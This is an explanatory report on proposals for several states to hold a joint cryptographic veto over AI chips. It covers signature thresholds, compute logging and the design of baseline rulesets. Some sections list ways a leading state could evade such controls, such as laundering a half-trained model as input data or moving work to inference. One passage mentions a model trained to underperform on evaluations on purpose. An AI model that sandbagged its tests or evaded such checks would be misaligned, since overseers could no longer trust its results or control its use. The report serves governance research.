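# Shared key control of AI chips: how several states could hold a joint veto over large training runs, and whether it would last

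## What a shared veto over AI chips is and what problem it is meant to solve

A shared veto over AI chips is a proposed arrangement in which several states must all consent before certain large computations can run, so any one of them can block a computation by refusing. Each state consents by providing a cryptographic signature, which the chips check before they start work. No such system exists yet. Researchers have described versions since 2024, at first as a way to restrain dangerous experiments. Later versions are more ambitious and aim to let a state that leads in AI make promises that will still bind it once it is far ahead of its rivals.

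### The commitment problem

Suppose that one state is well ahead in AI and its rivals worry about where this will end. The leader might offer them a deal. If they refrain from sanctions, sabotage or worse, it will later give them access to its best models, a share of the new wealth and a say in how the technology is used. But if its lead grows into economic and military dominance, the leader could drop the deal with few consequences, and its rivals can foresee this. Even if the leader is sincere when it signs, this gives them limited reassurance, because a different government may be in power when it is time to keep the promise.

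Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, counted it among the reasons rational states may fight even when a bargain would leave them all better off. In a made-up example, a declining state could gain 10 by attacking now, after subtracting the costs of the fight. The rising state wants to prevent the attack but can hand over only 4 today, so it must promise the other 6 for later. If power then shifts far and fast enough, the rising state will do better by keeping the 6. The declining state foresees this, values the offer at 4 and attacks. The war destroys resources the two states could have divided, even though neither misjudged the other.

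AI may produce this kind of shift. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an early lead could speed up the leader's own AI research, widening the gap until other states have no practical way to catch up. States that are militarily strong but falling behind in AI may then feel pressure to attack while their military strength still matters. The leader therefore has its own reason to want a promise it cannot break, because such an attack is more likely without one.

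Treaties normally rely on somebody being able to punish a breach, but a dominant state is assumed to have little to fear from anybody. A lock on the leader's chips would give its rivals a hold on its main means of production while they still have bargaining power, and they would keep that hold afterwards. If the leader stopped sharing in the fifth year, the rivals would stop signing, and the leader's large training runs would halt. Aarne and Petrie write that no participant could suddenly abandon the agreement, because none could rewrite the chips' rules alone. A state with its own chip industry could still leave gradually by making chips without the lock, but the others would have time to react.

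This answer has two weaknesses. First, the other states can use a veto to block the leader's training runs if it refuses to share, but they cannot force it to hand over a model or a payment if it is willing to accept that penalty. Second, the leader agrees to the lock when it is relatively weak and has the most reason to break the lock later, when it is strongest. A lock that today's engineers cannot defeat would be of little use if the leader's AI systems could defeat it five years later.

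### Why chips, and how a signature can control one

The lock would go on chips because computing power is easier to control than the other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs, which are data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and send anywhere, while computing power comes from physical objects. Training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes more computation than any other part of development. For a leading model, it occupies thousands of AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialised for training and running AI models. Developers usually wire these chips together in large data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. Such a site is hard to hide, and its owner can deny people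 access to it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm.

Very few companies can make these chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the nuclear goods under international supply controls has between 6 and 59, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). If the governments with authority over these few AI chip firms agreed, they could put a lock into nearly every new AI chip, though this would not cover chips already sold.

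The lock uses digital signatures. A signer generates two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to share. The signer uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from a message. Anybody with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has been altered. As long as the underlying mathematics holds up, nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a particular private key approved that exact wording. It does not hide the message, which would require encryption.

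A chip that stores a state's public key can check whether that state has approved an instruction, while the state keeps the private key in a vault in its own capital. In the simplest designs, the check is done by firmware, the low-level code that controls a chip's basic functions and runs underneath any software the user installs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how part of this is already commercial practice: NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused into it at manufacture and verifies the signature on its firmware when it starts up. A shared veto would keep that kind of check but change who has to sign. It would also have to cover firmware updates, since a state that could install new firmware alone could delete the check.

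The last part of the scheme is a rule for how many parties must sign a message before the chip accepts it. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n named parties must sign. The message might be new firmware or a licence, which is an expiring permission for the chip to do a set amount of work or run for a set time. If three states use a 3-of-3 rule, each holds a veto, but under a 2-of-3 rule none does, because the other two can approve a message without it.

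Engineers have two ways to implement such a rule. The chip can store all n public keys and count valid signatures, or the parties can use threshold signing. In threshold signing, the parties split one private key among themselves, and a set number of them must take part to produce a signature. No single party ever reassembles the key. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes threshold signing as the most widely deployed use of multi-party computation, a family of methods for computing jointly on secret inputs, in blockchain systems. Commercial services that look after digital assets already use it every day, but this use does not involve joint control by rival states.

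### From safety brake to balance of power

Sastry and colleagues gave an early account of the idea in February 2024, in a long survey of how governments could use control over computing power. They proposed using digital "votes" and "vetoes" to share a "start switch" for large training runs among several parties, or to give it to a third party that governs them. Makers would modify the chips and their software so that processing began only once every party had signed the workload. The aim was to improve safety by making sure the riskiest runs got a second look. For a domestic version, they suggested regulators, independent auditors or an international body as signers. They called the proposal "speculative" and thought that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

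As a precedent they pointed to permissive action links, which keep a nuclear weapon unusable until more than one authorised person helps unlock it. The parallel is only partial. Permissive action links guard a state's weapons against its own officers or a thief, and the state that owns the weapon also owns the lock and wants it to work. In a shared veto between rivals, the leading state would physically hold a device containing its competitors' lock, and might come to badly want that lock to fail.

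Sastry and colleagues also raised two objections that still stand. The first is that although requiring many parties to consent keeps any one of them from acting recklessly, it also gives each of them enormous power over technical progress. Systems with many vetoes have often blocked what their designers wanted to advance. The second is that a state needs details about a training run to judge it, and these may be the details a developer most wants to keep from competitors. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It might let a developer prove, for example, that a planned run stays within an agreed size. Sastry and colleagues suggested this as a research topic but did not offer a working method.

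Belfield took up the same mechanism later in 2024 for a different purpose, non-proliferation. In his scheme, a group of states that control the chip supply chain sells advanced chips only to countries that accept oversight of their AI development. Several parties would have to approve a large training run cryptographically before the chips began to work, which he calls "akin to distributing a veto". One benefit he sees is that smuggled chips would be worth little, because their use would never be approved. The leading states would belong to the group, and the controls would mainly restrict countries outside it. Belfield rejects a joint American and Chinese AI project as neither feasible nor desirable.

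This idea was extended to binding the leader in work on the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a proposed add-on that enforces agreed rules on an AI chip. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) raised the prospect of "genuinely multilateral control" over the most advanced AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller design, in which anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states could set its rules. The paper mentions requiring several states to approve large new training runs, as a fallback if milder measures fail to calm the competition.

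Aarne and Petrie then present the mutual veto as a tool of power politics, one of seven ways they list to keep any state from getting too far ahead. Others include caps on training and a shared international project. The veto could cover access to computing power in general, or only training runs and deployments that break new ground. They do not expect states to use it often, but a lagging state that could halt the leader's progress would have leverage to negotiate for a slower pace or a share of the technology. They compare the veto to a less explosive form of the deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. The lock is meant to let a state stop a project by withholding its signature, without attacking anyone's territory. Aarne and Petrie call guarantees of this type "relatively radical, speculative ideas".

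### How far along the technology is

The most systematic check on readiness comes from Ansari, a computer scientist who in April 2026 graded twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale, from "currently deployable" down to "speculative". Multiparty control of training runs landed on the bottom step, which he reserves for concepts without a clear path to implementation. He found no prototype. Several design questions were still open:

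- how to manage the keys
- what the chips should do when a signatory fails to respond
- how to choose the signatories
- how much delay the approval step would add at the start of a run

Most of these are questions about institutions as much as circuits. Ansari places the underlying lock, whether a regularly renewed licence or an off-switch built into the hardware, one step higher in readiness, though it still requires research and development. On his reading, a lock with one key-holder is closer to reality than a lock with several, even though the mathematics of joint signing is old. That seems right, but a working single-key lock would still leave much unresolved, because a chip that one government can switch off is an export control. Rivals would have to agree on keys, deadlines and a trusted design before it became a shared veto.

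There is little sign of progress since April. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes one of the more detailed hardware designs, mentions approval by several parties only as something that hardware could enable. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. They list licensing through firmware in three proposals and approval by an authority before training in four, but have no separate category for signing by several states. In late November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still described the available ways for the two countries to check each other's commitments as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing. No prototype of a multiparty lock appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

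### Three blocs and a million chips

Suppose three blocs of states, A, B and C, have signed an agreement that covers one million locked AI chips, most of them in A's data centres. A leads in AI, and B and C follow at some distance. Each chip stores the public keys of the three blocs, and the starting rule is 3-of-3. A has promised B and C access to its models and a share of the proceeds if they don't interfere while it pulls ahead.

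A wants to train its next model on 200,000 of the chips. It tells B and C as much about the planned run as the agreement requires. If both are satisfied, each signs the licence, A adds its own signature, and the chips check all three and begin. If C withholds its signature, the chips do not start the job, even if A and B want it to run. Some years later, A is dominant and decides to stop sharing. B and C let the current licences expire and sign no new ones. A can then resume sharing, bargain for better terms, try to defeat the lock, or build chips without one.

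The blocs, the agreement, the million chips and the 200,000 are all invented, and A, B and C do not stand for particular countries, but the chip numbers are of a realistic order of magnitude. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a million would be about 5 per cent of the total. They also equate 10 megawatts of data-centre power with roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, so a million would need around one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The lock is the least realistic feature, since none of today's frontier AI chips has one that requires the signatures of three rival powers.

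## Choosing what the keys control

The blocs have to decide what requires a signature, which could be any use of a chip or only the largest training runs. The choice determines how much harm a refusal does and how much the chips must be able to detect about the computations they run. The table lists five options, roughly from the easiest to build to the hardest. A chip can easily check a signature on a rule update, but rule changes come late in the table because rules are only useful if the chips can apply them.

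| What needs a signature | What a refusal stops | What the chips must be able to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Running a chip at all | All work on the chip once its licence expires | Whether the licence is valid |
| Joining chips into a large cluster | Any job that needs more linked chips than the rules allow | Which other chips they exchange data with |
| A training run above a set size, or of a new kind | The next frontier model | How much computation, and what kind, went into a model |
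| A change to the rules on the chips | Looser or tighter rules | Whether the update is valid, and whatever the rules refer to |
| A much larger deployment of an existing model | Running the model in many more copies | Which model is running, and on how many chips in total |

### A veto on computing power or on frontier training

Aarne and Petrie describe two forms of mutual veto. In the simpler one, each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing power, whatever its use, by declining to renew an operating licence. The other covers only training runs and deployments that go beyond what has been done before, and they expect it to be harder to build.

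A veto on frontier training requires the hardware to recognise more than an expiring licence does. A chip can enforce an expiring licence by checking a signature and tracking time or work done, whether it is training a model, serving a chatbot or simulating the weather. To enforce the veto, thousands of chips must together establish that they are working on the same run, how large it is and whether it is new in any relevant way. A single chip cannot determine this, because most AI work consists of the same multiplications of large grids of numbers. The owner may also be trying to disguise the run.

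The licence has to expire because the owner controls what reaches the chip and, as Petrie and colleagues point out, could block a stop signal. With an expiring licence, a state can refuse by not approving a renewal.

If A stops sharing, a veto on computing power lets B and C shut down every locked chip that A owns. This gives them a lot of leverage, but a general shutdown would also affect many users who have nothing to do with frontier development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A could also retaliate by refusing to license the chips in B and C. B and C's threat of a shutdown would be believable if A abandoned the whole agreement, but much less so over a late payment or a disputed audit.

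A veto on frontier training is less disruptive to use, because existing services keep running while A's next model is delayed. B and C could therefore credibly threaten it in an ordinary dispute. But if A's current model is already good enough to make A dominant, blocking the next one comes too late, and B and C would need some control over how widely A runs the model it has.

### Approving clusters

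A veto on clusters falls between these two. Belfield suggests limiting the bandwidth between chips so that nobody can join them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. He adds that exporters could sell these limited chips to countries that would not otherwise get them.

Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the engineering companion to their work on international security, describes a protocol that could make this limit adjustable. It relies on a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that monitors an AI chip and enforces the agreed rules on it. The operator first declares which chips will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor finds its recipients in this plan and requests permission from an outside governance system to send to them. If the system approves, it returns a certificate and the recipients' public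 keys, and it can attach limits on bandwidth or time. The processor then encrypts all outgoing data with a fresh key and gives that key only to the approved recipients, so no other chip can read the data.

In the running example, the certificate would need signatures from A, B and C. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between H100s would take about 3 per cent of a chip's computing power, so this overhead is not the main obstacle.

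This would let C refuse a 200,000-chip cluster without knowing what A planned to run on it. But the rule would treat a training run and a large scientific simulation alike. It would also do little to limit deployment, since a company can serve a model as thousands of separate copies, each on a small group of chips.

Where to draw the line is also unclear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a ban on training spread over more than 16 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of a bandwidth limit that would block frontier training but permit other high-performance computing.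 Training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken any such limit, as a later section discusses.

### Counting the computation behind a model

A veto on large training runs needs a trigger, usually the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and bans anything larger. The largest known training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 500 times the level of the ban.

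Existing regulation relies on the figures that developers report. A developer could claim that 80 per cent of a data centre is serving customers when the whole site is training one model, or pass off a single long run as several unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne propose a count that travels with the data. It assumes that the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data enters and leaves the chip, and that it can log the operations the chip performs. It works as follows:

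1. The operator switches each chip off and on again, which clears anything left in its memory.
2. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new session identifier and sets that session's count to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its entire log, which lists every session that could have contributed to the data and the count for each.
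4. The receiving processor adds any sessions that are missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

The sum of the entries is the amount of computation that could have influenced the result. The log keeps a separate entry for each source because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If the first chip added the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000. With separate entries, it records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for the other chip, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

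A log covering a million sources, the number of locked chips in the running example, would take about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that chips routinely send each other. When a finished model leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor can issue a signed certificate containing the log, so the count carries over if somebody later builds on the model.

### How outside data could hide earlier work

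Chips also take in data that has no log, such as training text or user requests. A could exploit this by running a training job up to the limit, exporting the half-finished model and feeding it back in disguised as ordinary training data. The count would then restart from zero. Petrie and Aarne call this laundering and suggest two remedies.

One is an audit. The guarantee processor records a hash of the incoming data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. An auditor inspects the same data, perhaps by sampling it and checking where it came from, and certifies that humans produced it. If the hash of the audited data matches the recorded one, the incoming data is what the auditor certified.

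The other remedy is to delay outside data. The chips would accept it only if an auditor or a public blockchain had recorded its hash a set time earlier. A could still launder its work, but it would have to wait each time. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter immediately, as long as the log tracked the total.

Petrie and Aarne illustrate the delay with a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait between runs. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP would need ten runs, each continuing from the last, which they conclude would take at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the waiting would take 27 months, plus the time for the runs themselves.

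That time can be estimated for A's 200,000 chips. An H100-class chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Training might use 35 per cent of this, the top of the range assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). At that rate a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 17 days and ten take five and a half months, which brings the total to about 32 months. Without the cap, A would finish in five and a half months. The delay therefore means A takes about six times as long, but it does not stop A, which could also use the nearly three years to find ways to get more out of each operation.

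For chips working on the same model at the same time, a much shorter delay might be enough. They have to exchange data constantly, so Petrie and Aarne think even a few seconds could be a serious obstacle.

### Recognising a new kind of training

Operations can be counted, but whether a run is of a new kind is a matter of judgement, which chips would need some way to approximate. A developer could declare each operation in advance or as it happens, and the guarantee processor could recompute random samples to check the declaration. Petrie and Aarne regard this as the most promising line of research, but it still needs a lot of work.

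Another approach is to classify workloads by their outward signs, such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But the users were cooperative, and he found no systematic test against owners trying to hide what they were doing. A state that did not mind failed attempts could keep altering its workload until it got past the classifier. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but rival states would probably insist on seeing how it works.

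Developers could also split a system into parts. In a mixture of experts, separate networks each handle a share of the inputs, so a developer could train each network below the threshold and combine them afterwards. Petrie and colleagues expect this to reduce performance somewhat, and suggest setting thresholds low enough to account for it. A size limit with some margin therefore seems achievable sooner than a reliable test for novelty, which would require people to read a description of the run.

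### What a veto on pretraining would miss

Thresholds make most sense if a model's abilities come mainly from one enormous pretraining run, the stage in which it learns general patterns from a large body of data. But companies now use their chips mostly for other work. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, which is training material generated by other models. These are shares of spending. Final runs tend to use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so their share of computing operations is probably somewhat higher.

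Inference, the running of a trained model, also takes a large part of computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they accounted for around 5 per cent of the total, and a veto that covered only those runs would not affect the other 95 per cent. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out tasks as agents, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

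Training and inference have also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the developer trains the model to favour what scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, so the chips doing it look much like chips serving customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes how a developer could exploit this to get around a limit on research computing. An outside company could generate the attempts or synthetic data and send back the graded results, or the developer could train on records of its customers' use. The paper proposes that companies agree to do neither, and that auditors inside the companies check that they comply.

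The travelling log would help if the outside company also used locked chips, because its results would arrive with their counts attached. But Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the log might miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at synthetic reasoning. This was a minor caveat for pretraining, but it matters far more when a developer generates many attempts to keep the few good ones.

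More computing power at inference can also substitute for training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a companion to his hardware survey, sets out four ways to stay under a training threshold that other researchers had identified:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding a model after its initial training
- spending more computing power when the model answers

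A log that follows the data should catch the first three, provided the earlier model was trained on locked chips, but it would not catch the last. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or tries many answers. He compares the European, American and British approaches to thresholds and finds that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

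AI that does AI research is the most serious gap in a lock meant to bind a leader. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter stating that the world lacks the tools to pace "automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). Such research consists largely of inference and experiments. Aarne and Petrie warn that even with caps on training, a state with more computing power could use it to run AI research assistants and improve its algorithms faster. In the running example, A could accept a cap on training and use its remaining chips to find ways to get more out of each capped run. B and C would still hold a veto over large training runs, but those runs would account for a shrinking share of A's lead.

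### Vetoing a deployment

B and C could respond by also requiring signatures for large deployments. Petrie and colleagues describe a mechanism that could support this, called controlled deployment. Chips would release a powerful model only in encrypted form, and only to other approved chips, which would run it with agreed safeguards. If each new batch of chips needed a certificate, C could agree to let A run a model on 100,000 chips but not on 500,000.

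This would give B and C leverage over the model A already has, which a veto on training cannot do. It is also the hardest option to enforce. A large deployment consists of many small jobs that each look harmless, so the chips would need to keep a reliable total across all of A's data centres. A might also alter a model slightly and present it as a different one. And a chip cannot detect what people do with its output. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system, which looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

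Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that fifteen build on technology already in commercial use. But he judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and A would be such a state.

AI Futures Project suggests restricting which models may do AI research. Companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier for this work, so a new model could not immediately speed up work on its successor. Auditors would have to decide which activities count as AI research. This seems easier with inspectors inside a company than with a rule on a chip.

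### Signing rules instead of runs

The blocs could also agree on a ruleset, stored on each chip, that determines which computations the chip may run. They would then sign only changes to the ruleset, not individual runs. Aarne and Petrie call a state or bloc whose signature a change requires an approver. A would not need permission for each run that complies, and because everybody's chips carry the same rules, B and C could not easily single out one of A's projects.

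How much C can stop this way depends on what happens when the approvers fail to agree. If the old rules stay in force, C can only preserve what they already allow. That helps if the rules contain a cap A wants to raise, but not against something they don't cover. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, however, each version of the rules expires after a period such as three months. If the chips then lock down, refusing to sign the next version has the same effect as a veto on computing power. To avoid this, Aarne and Petrie suggest that some fraction of the approvers could extend the current version. The next section discusses how large that fraction should be.

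A veto on rule changes can also hinder safety, because a new restriction needs every approver's consent and the least cautious approver can block it. Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules could only become more permissive. This would protect owners against abusive restrictions, but the blocs could no longer tighten the rules after discovering a new danger.

### The baseline ruleset

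The effect of a refusal also depends on what the chips can do without a signature. A baseline ruleset is the set of uses a chip still permits when its licence or ruleset expires. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights and describe two kinds of use it might protect. It could allow any computation on a cluster small enough to be harmless, if the cluster's connection to the outside is too slow for it to work as part of a larger one. It could also allow particular workloads that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a named model with named safeguards. Ansari describes a cruder fallback from a design by RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip without a licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

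A higher baseline makes the lock easier to accept, because nobody can switch off another state's everyday services, but it also leaves B and C with less to withhold. Petrie and Aarne see no simple way to choose the level. If it is too high, the mechanism can govern very little, and if it is too low, it hardly differs from having no baseline.

Another problem is that the other states cannot force owners to replace the baseline, because owners must be able to count on it. Any loophole in it may therefore stay open for the life of the chip, and a model that seemed safe when the blocs approved it may turn out to be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology and might have to come later. But early versions are the most likely to rely on a blunt veto over computing power, and that is where a baseline would be most useful.

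### Separating research chips from deployment chips

A baseline would allow different rules for research and everyday use. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the full ruleset and veto could apply to chips for AI research, while chips for deployment run under a baseline that prevents their use for research. Petrie and colleagues imagine most inference chips working without a licence, so owners would apply for one only to develop new models.

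In the running example, A might register 200,000 chips for research and 800,000 for deployment. If C withheld its signature, the research chips would stop, but hospitals and businesses could keep using approved models. This would make the veto much easier to use than one that shut down all the chips, and the chips would not have to detect whether a particular run was new.

It would be difficult to keep research off the deployment chips. Reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data would leave those chips in large volumes, and the research chips could refuse data that arrived without a log or an audit. But the results of automated research are much smaller. An improved training algorithm might fit on a few pages, which an employee could read off a screen and type in elsewhere, and no plausible limit on data transfers would prevent that. If the baseline only forbade training on deployment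 chips, A could therefore still run automated researchers on 800,000 of them. B and C would have reason to insist that the baseline also list the permitted models and limit how many chips each may use, which brings back the problems of enforcing a veto on deployment.

### What B and C would need to know

How much A has to disclose depends on what the veto is for. If B and C use it to hold A to its promises, they mainly need to know whether A is keeping them. They can see whether the payments arrive and whether they have access to the models, so they could refuse to renew a licence without learning anything about A's research. If they want to judge whether a particular run is safe or would upset the balance of power, they need to know at least how large it is, which model it starts from, what A will test during the run and where A intends to deploy the result.

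Petrie and colleagues propose having chips sign receipts for their work and combining these into more general statements. B and C might learn that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train without seeing the exact figure or the method. Receipts could also support a claim that no forbidden run took place in A's data centres, if the receipts account for all the capacity there and none of the listed jobs contributed to such a run.

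The same approach could cover tests of a model's abilities. The developer would keep the model secret, the evaluator would keep the questions secret, and only the score would be revealed. Researchers have built a prototype using confidential computing, a hardware feature that shields data from the machine's owner. But a developer might train a model to do badly on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem, and A would have an obvious motive to try it if a high score could lead to a refusal.

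Some questions may require more disclosure than A would like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the approval of individual workloads as moderately feasible, within two to five years, but warns that the verifier may need substantial access to the algorithms. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an inspector could examine detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. In future, an AI agent might do the inspection and report only its conclusion. Even then, B and C would learn from the request when A was planning a large run and roughly how big it was.

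Another option, which Petrie and Aarne mention, is to give regulators access to logs only after a set delay, when the methods in them are less valuable to competitors. B and C could not use such logs to stop the run being logged. But with short licences, they could refuse the next renewal if they learned from the logs that A had misdescribed what it was doing.

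## Choosing how many signatures are needed

Every chip in the running example stores the public keys of A, B and C, and a number, k, which sets how many of the three must sign a licence. An engineer could change k by editing a single character. Depending on k, the same hardware can bind A, leave A free, or let A and B shut down C. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models how groups might govern AI agents through licences for computing power, calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority". When three rivals hold one key each, any group of at least k of them holds that authority.

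| k | Who can run A's chips | Who can stop them | Whom the others can gang up on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any bloc, including A on its own | Only all three blocs together | Nobody, because each bloc can license itself |
| 2 | Any two blocs | Any two blocs | Any bloc that the other two turn against |
| 3 | Only all three blocs together | Any one bloc | Nobody needs to gang up, because one refusal is enough |

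A will always sign for its own chips, so it needs k - 1 signatures from other states. With k = 1 it needs none, and the lock does not restrict it. With k = 2 it needs a signature from either B or C, and with k = 3 it needs both. Only k = 3 is a shared veto in the strict sense, because either B or C alone can then stop A. With k = 2, they can stop A only as long as both refuse to sign.

### The arithmetic of blocking

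If r of the n parties refuse to sign, n − r signatures remain. The chip rejects the message if n − r is less than k, which means r is greater than n − k. The smallest number of refusals that blocks a decision is therefore n − k + 1. For three blocs, that is three refusals when k = 1, two when k = 2 and one when k = 3, which matches the table.

If an update needs k signatures out of n, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. With ten votes and k = 7, three refusals still leave the seven signatures needed to pass the update, so it takes four to stop it.

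The slip could matter in a negotiation over weighted votes. Suppose A gets four of the ten votes, B and C get three each, and k is 7. The n − k formula gives all three blocs a veto, but only A has one. A can pass a rule with either B or C, whereas B and C together have only six votes and can pass nothing without A. B and C might sign such a deal believing that they had the same veto as A.

If approval requires k of n signatures, blocking requires n − k + 1 refusals. Lowering k by one therefore raises the number of refusals needed to block by one, so no choice of k gives the blocs both quick decisions and an easy veto.

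### Who can change the count

Petrie and Aarne include short sample code for the check. The chip hashes the new firmware and goes through the attached signatures. It ignores signatures from anyone not on its list and repeat signatures from the same signer, so A cannot be counted three times. It checks the rest against the stored public keys and accepts the firmware once it has counted k valid signatures.

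Different decisions can have different thresholds. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. *Governable AI* (2025), a separate design for enforcing rules on AI through hardware, also lets any M of N authorised people validate new rules, and compares this to a vote in parliament. But a party that loses a vote in parliament can hope to win the next election, while C may never be in the majority if A and B are firm allies.

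An update can also change the list of signers, or k itself. The original conception of flexHEG relied on this. In *flexHEG*, a talk on what such hardware would have to do, Dalrymple (2025) asked for "a quorum to change the quorum", so that one state or a few could start the scheme and admit others later without making new chips.

The same feature could also be used to remove a member. If a licence needs three signatures but a firmware update needs only two, A and B can install firmware that drops C's key. To prevent this, the blocs would have to require at least as many signatures to change the number needed as to do anything that number protects. If every threshold is three, C keeps its veto unless it signs a change that removes it.

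### A licence from anyone or from everyone

Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting an operating licence signed by any one of several major states. An owner's chips would then be disabled only if all of those states refused to sign, which protects owners against a single hostile government. Petrie and colleagues list both this option and the opposite one, in which all or most of the governments must sign.

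The permissive version is attractive to a small country that buys its chips abroad, because its data centres keep running as long as one of the three blocs is friendly. But it does nothing to solve the commitment problem, because A can license itself for ever. Requiring every bloc to sign would bind A, but the small country's hospitals might then depend on the goodwill of three governments. The blocs could avoid this by setting k = 3 for chips in their own territory and k = 1 for chips elsewhere. They would then need some way to stop A from moving its work abroad.

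Another way to limit abuse is to make it impossible to refuse signatures for particular chips only. In the essay *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes that industrial AI chips should run only if three major international bodies all sign each week, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not name a device, so there would be no practical way to authorise one chip without authorising all the others. Buterin wants this as an emergency brake that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

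In the running example, B could then stop A's chips only by stopping its own. B is unlikely to do that over a late payment, so the design makes petty extortion less likely. It also makes B's threat less believable in moderately serious disputes, where B might have a fair complaint. Licences that name specific chips have the opposite effect, because B can refuse to renew A's licence while its own data centres stay on, until A retaliates by refusing to renew B's.

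### Consensus or weighted votes

Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every approver to sign any change to the rules. They have in mind a small set of major states or blocs as approvers, whose keys go into the chips at assembly. A larger, more varied set would make it harder for one group to push through rules that serve its own politics, but agreement would take longer, which is a problem when the technology changes quickly.

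States outside the set may see little reason to cooperate, so Aarne and Petrie suggest a collective seat, with one signature for a group of smaller states. The group would need its own voting rule. Suppose nine states share seat C. It takes five of them to withhold C's signature if they decide by simple majority, but any one of them can stop A's chips if they decide by consensus.

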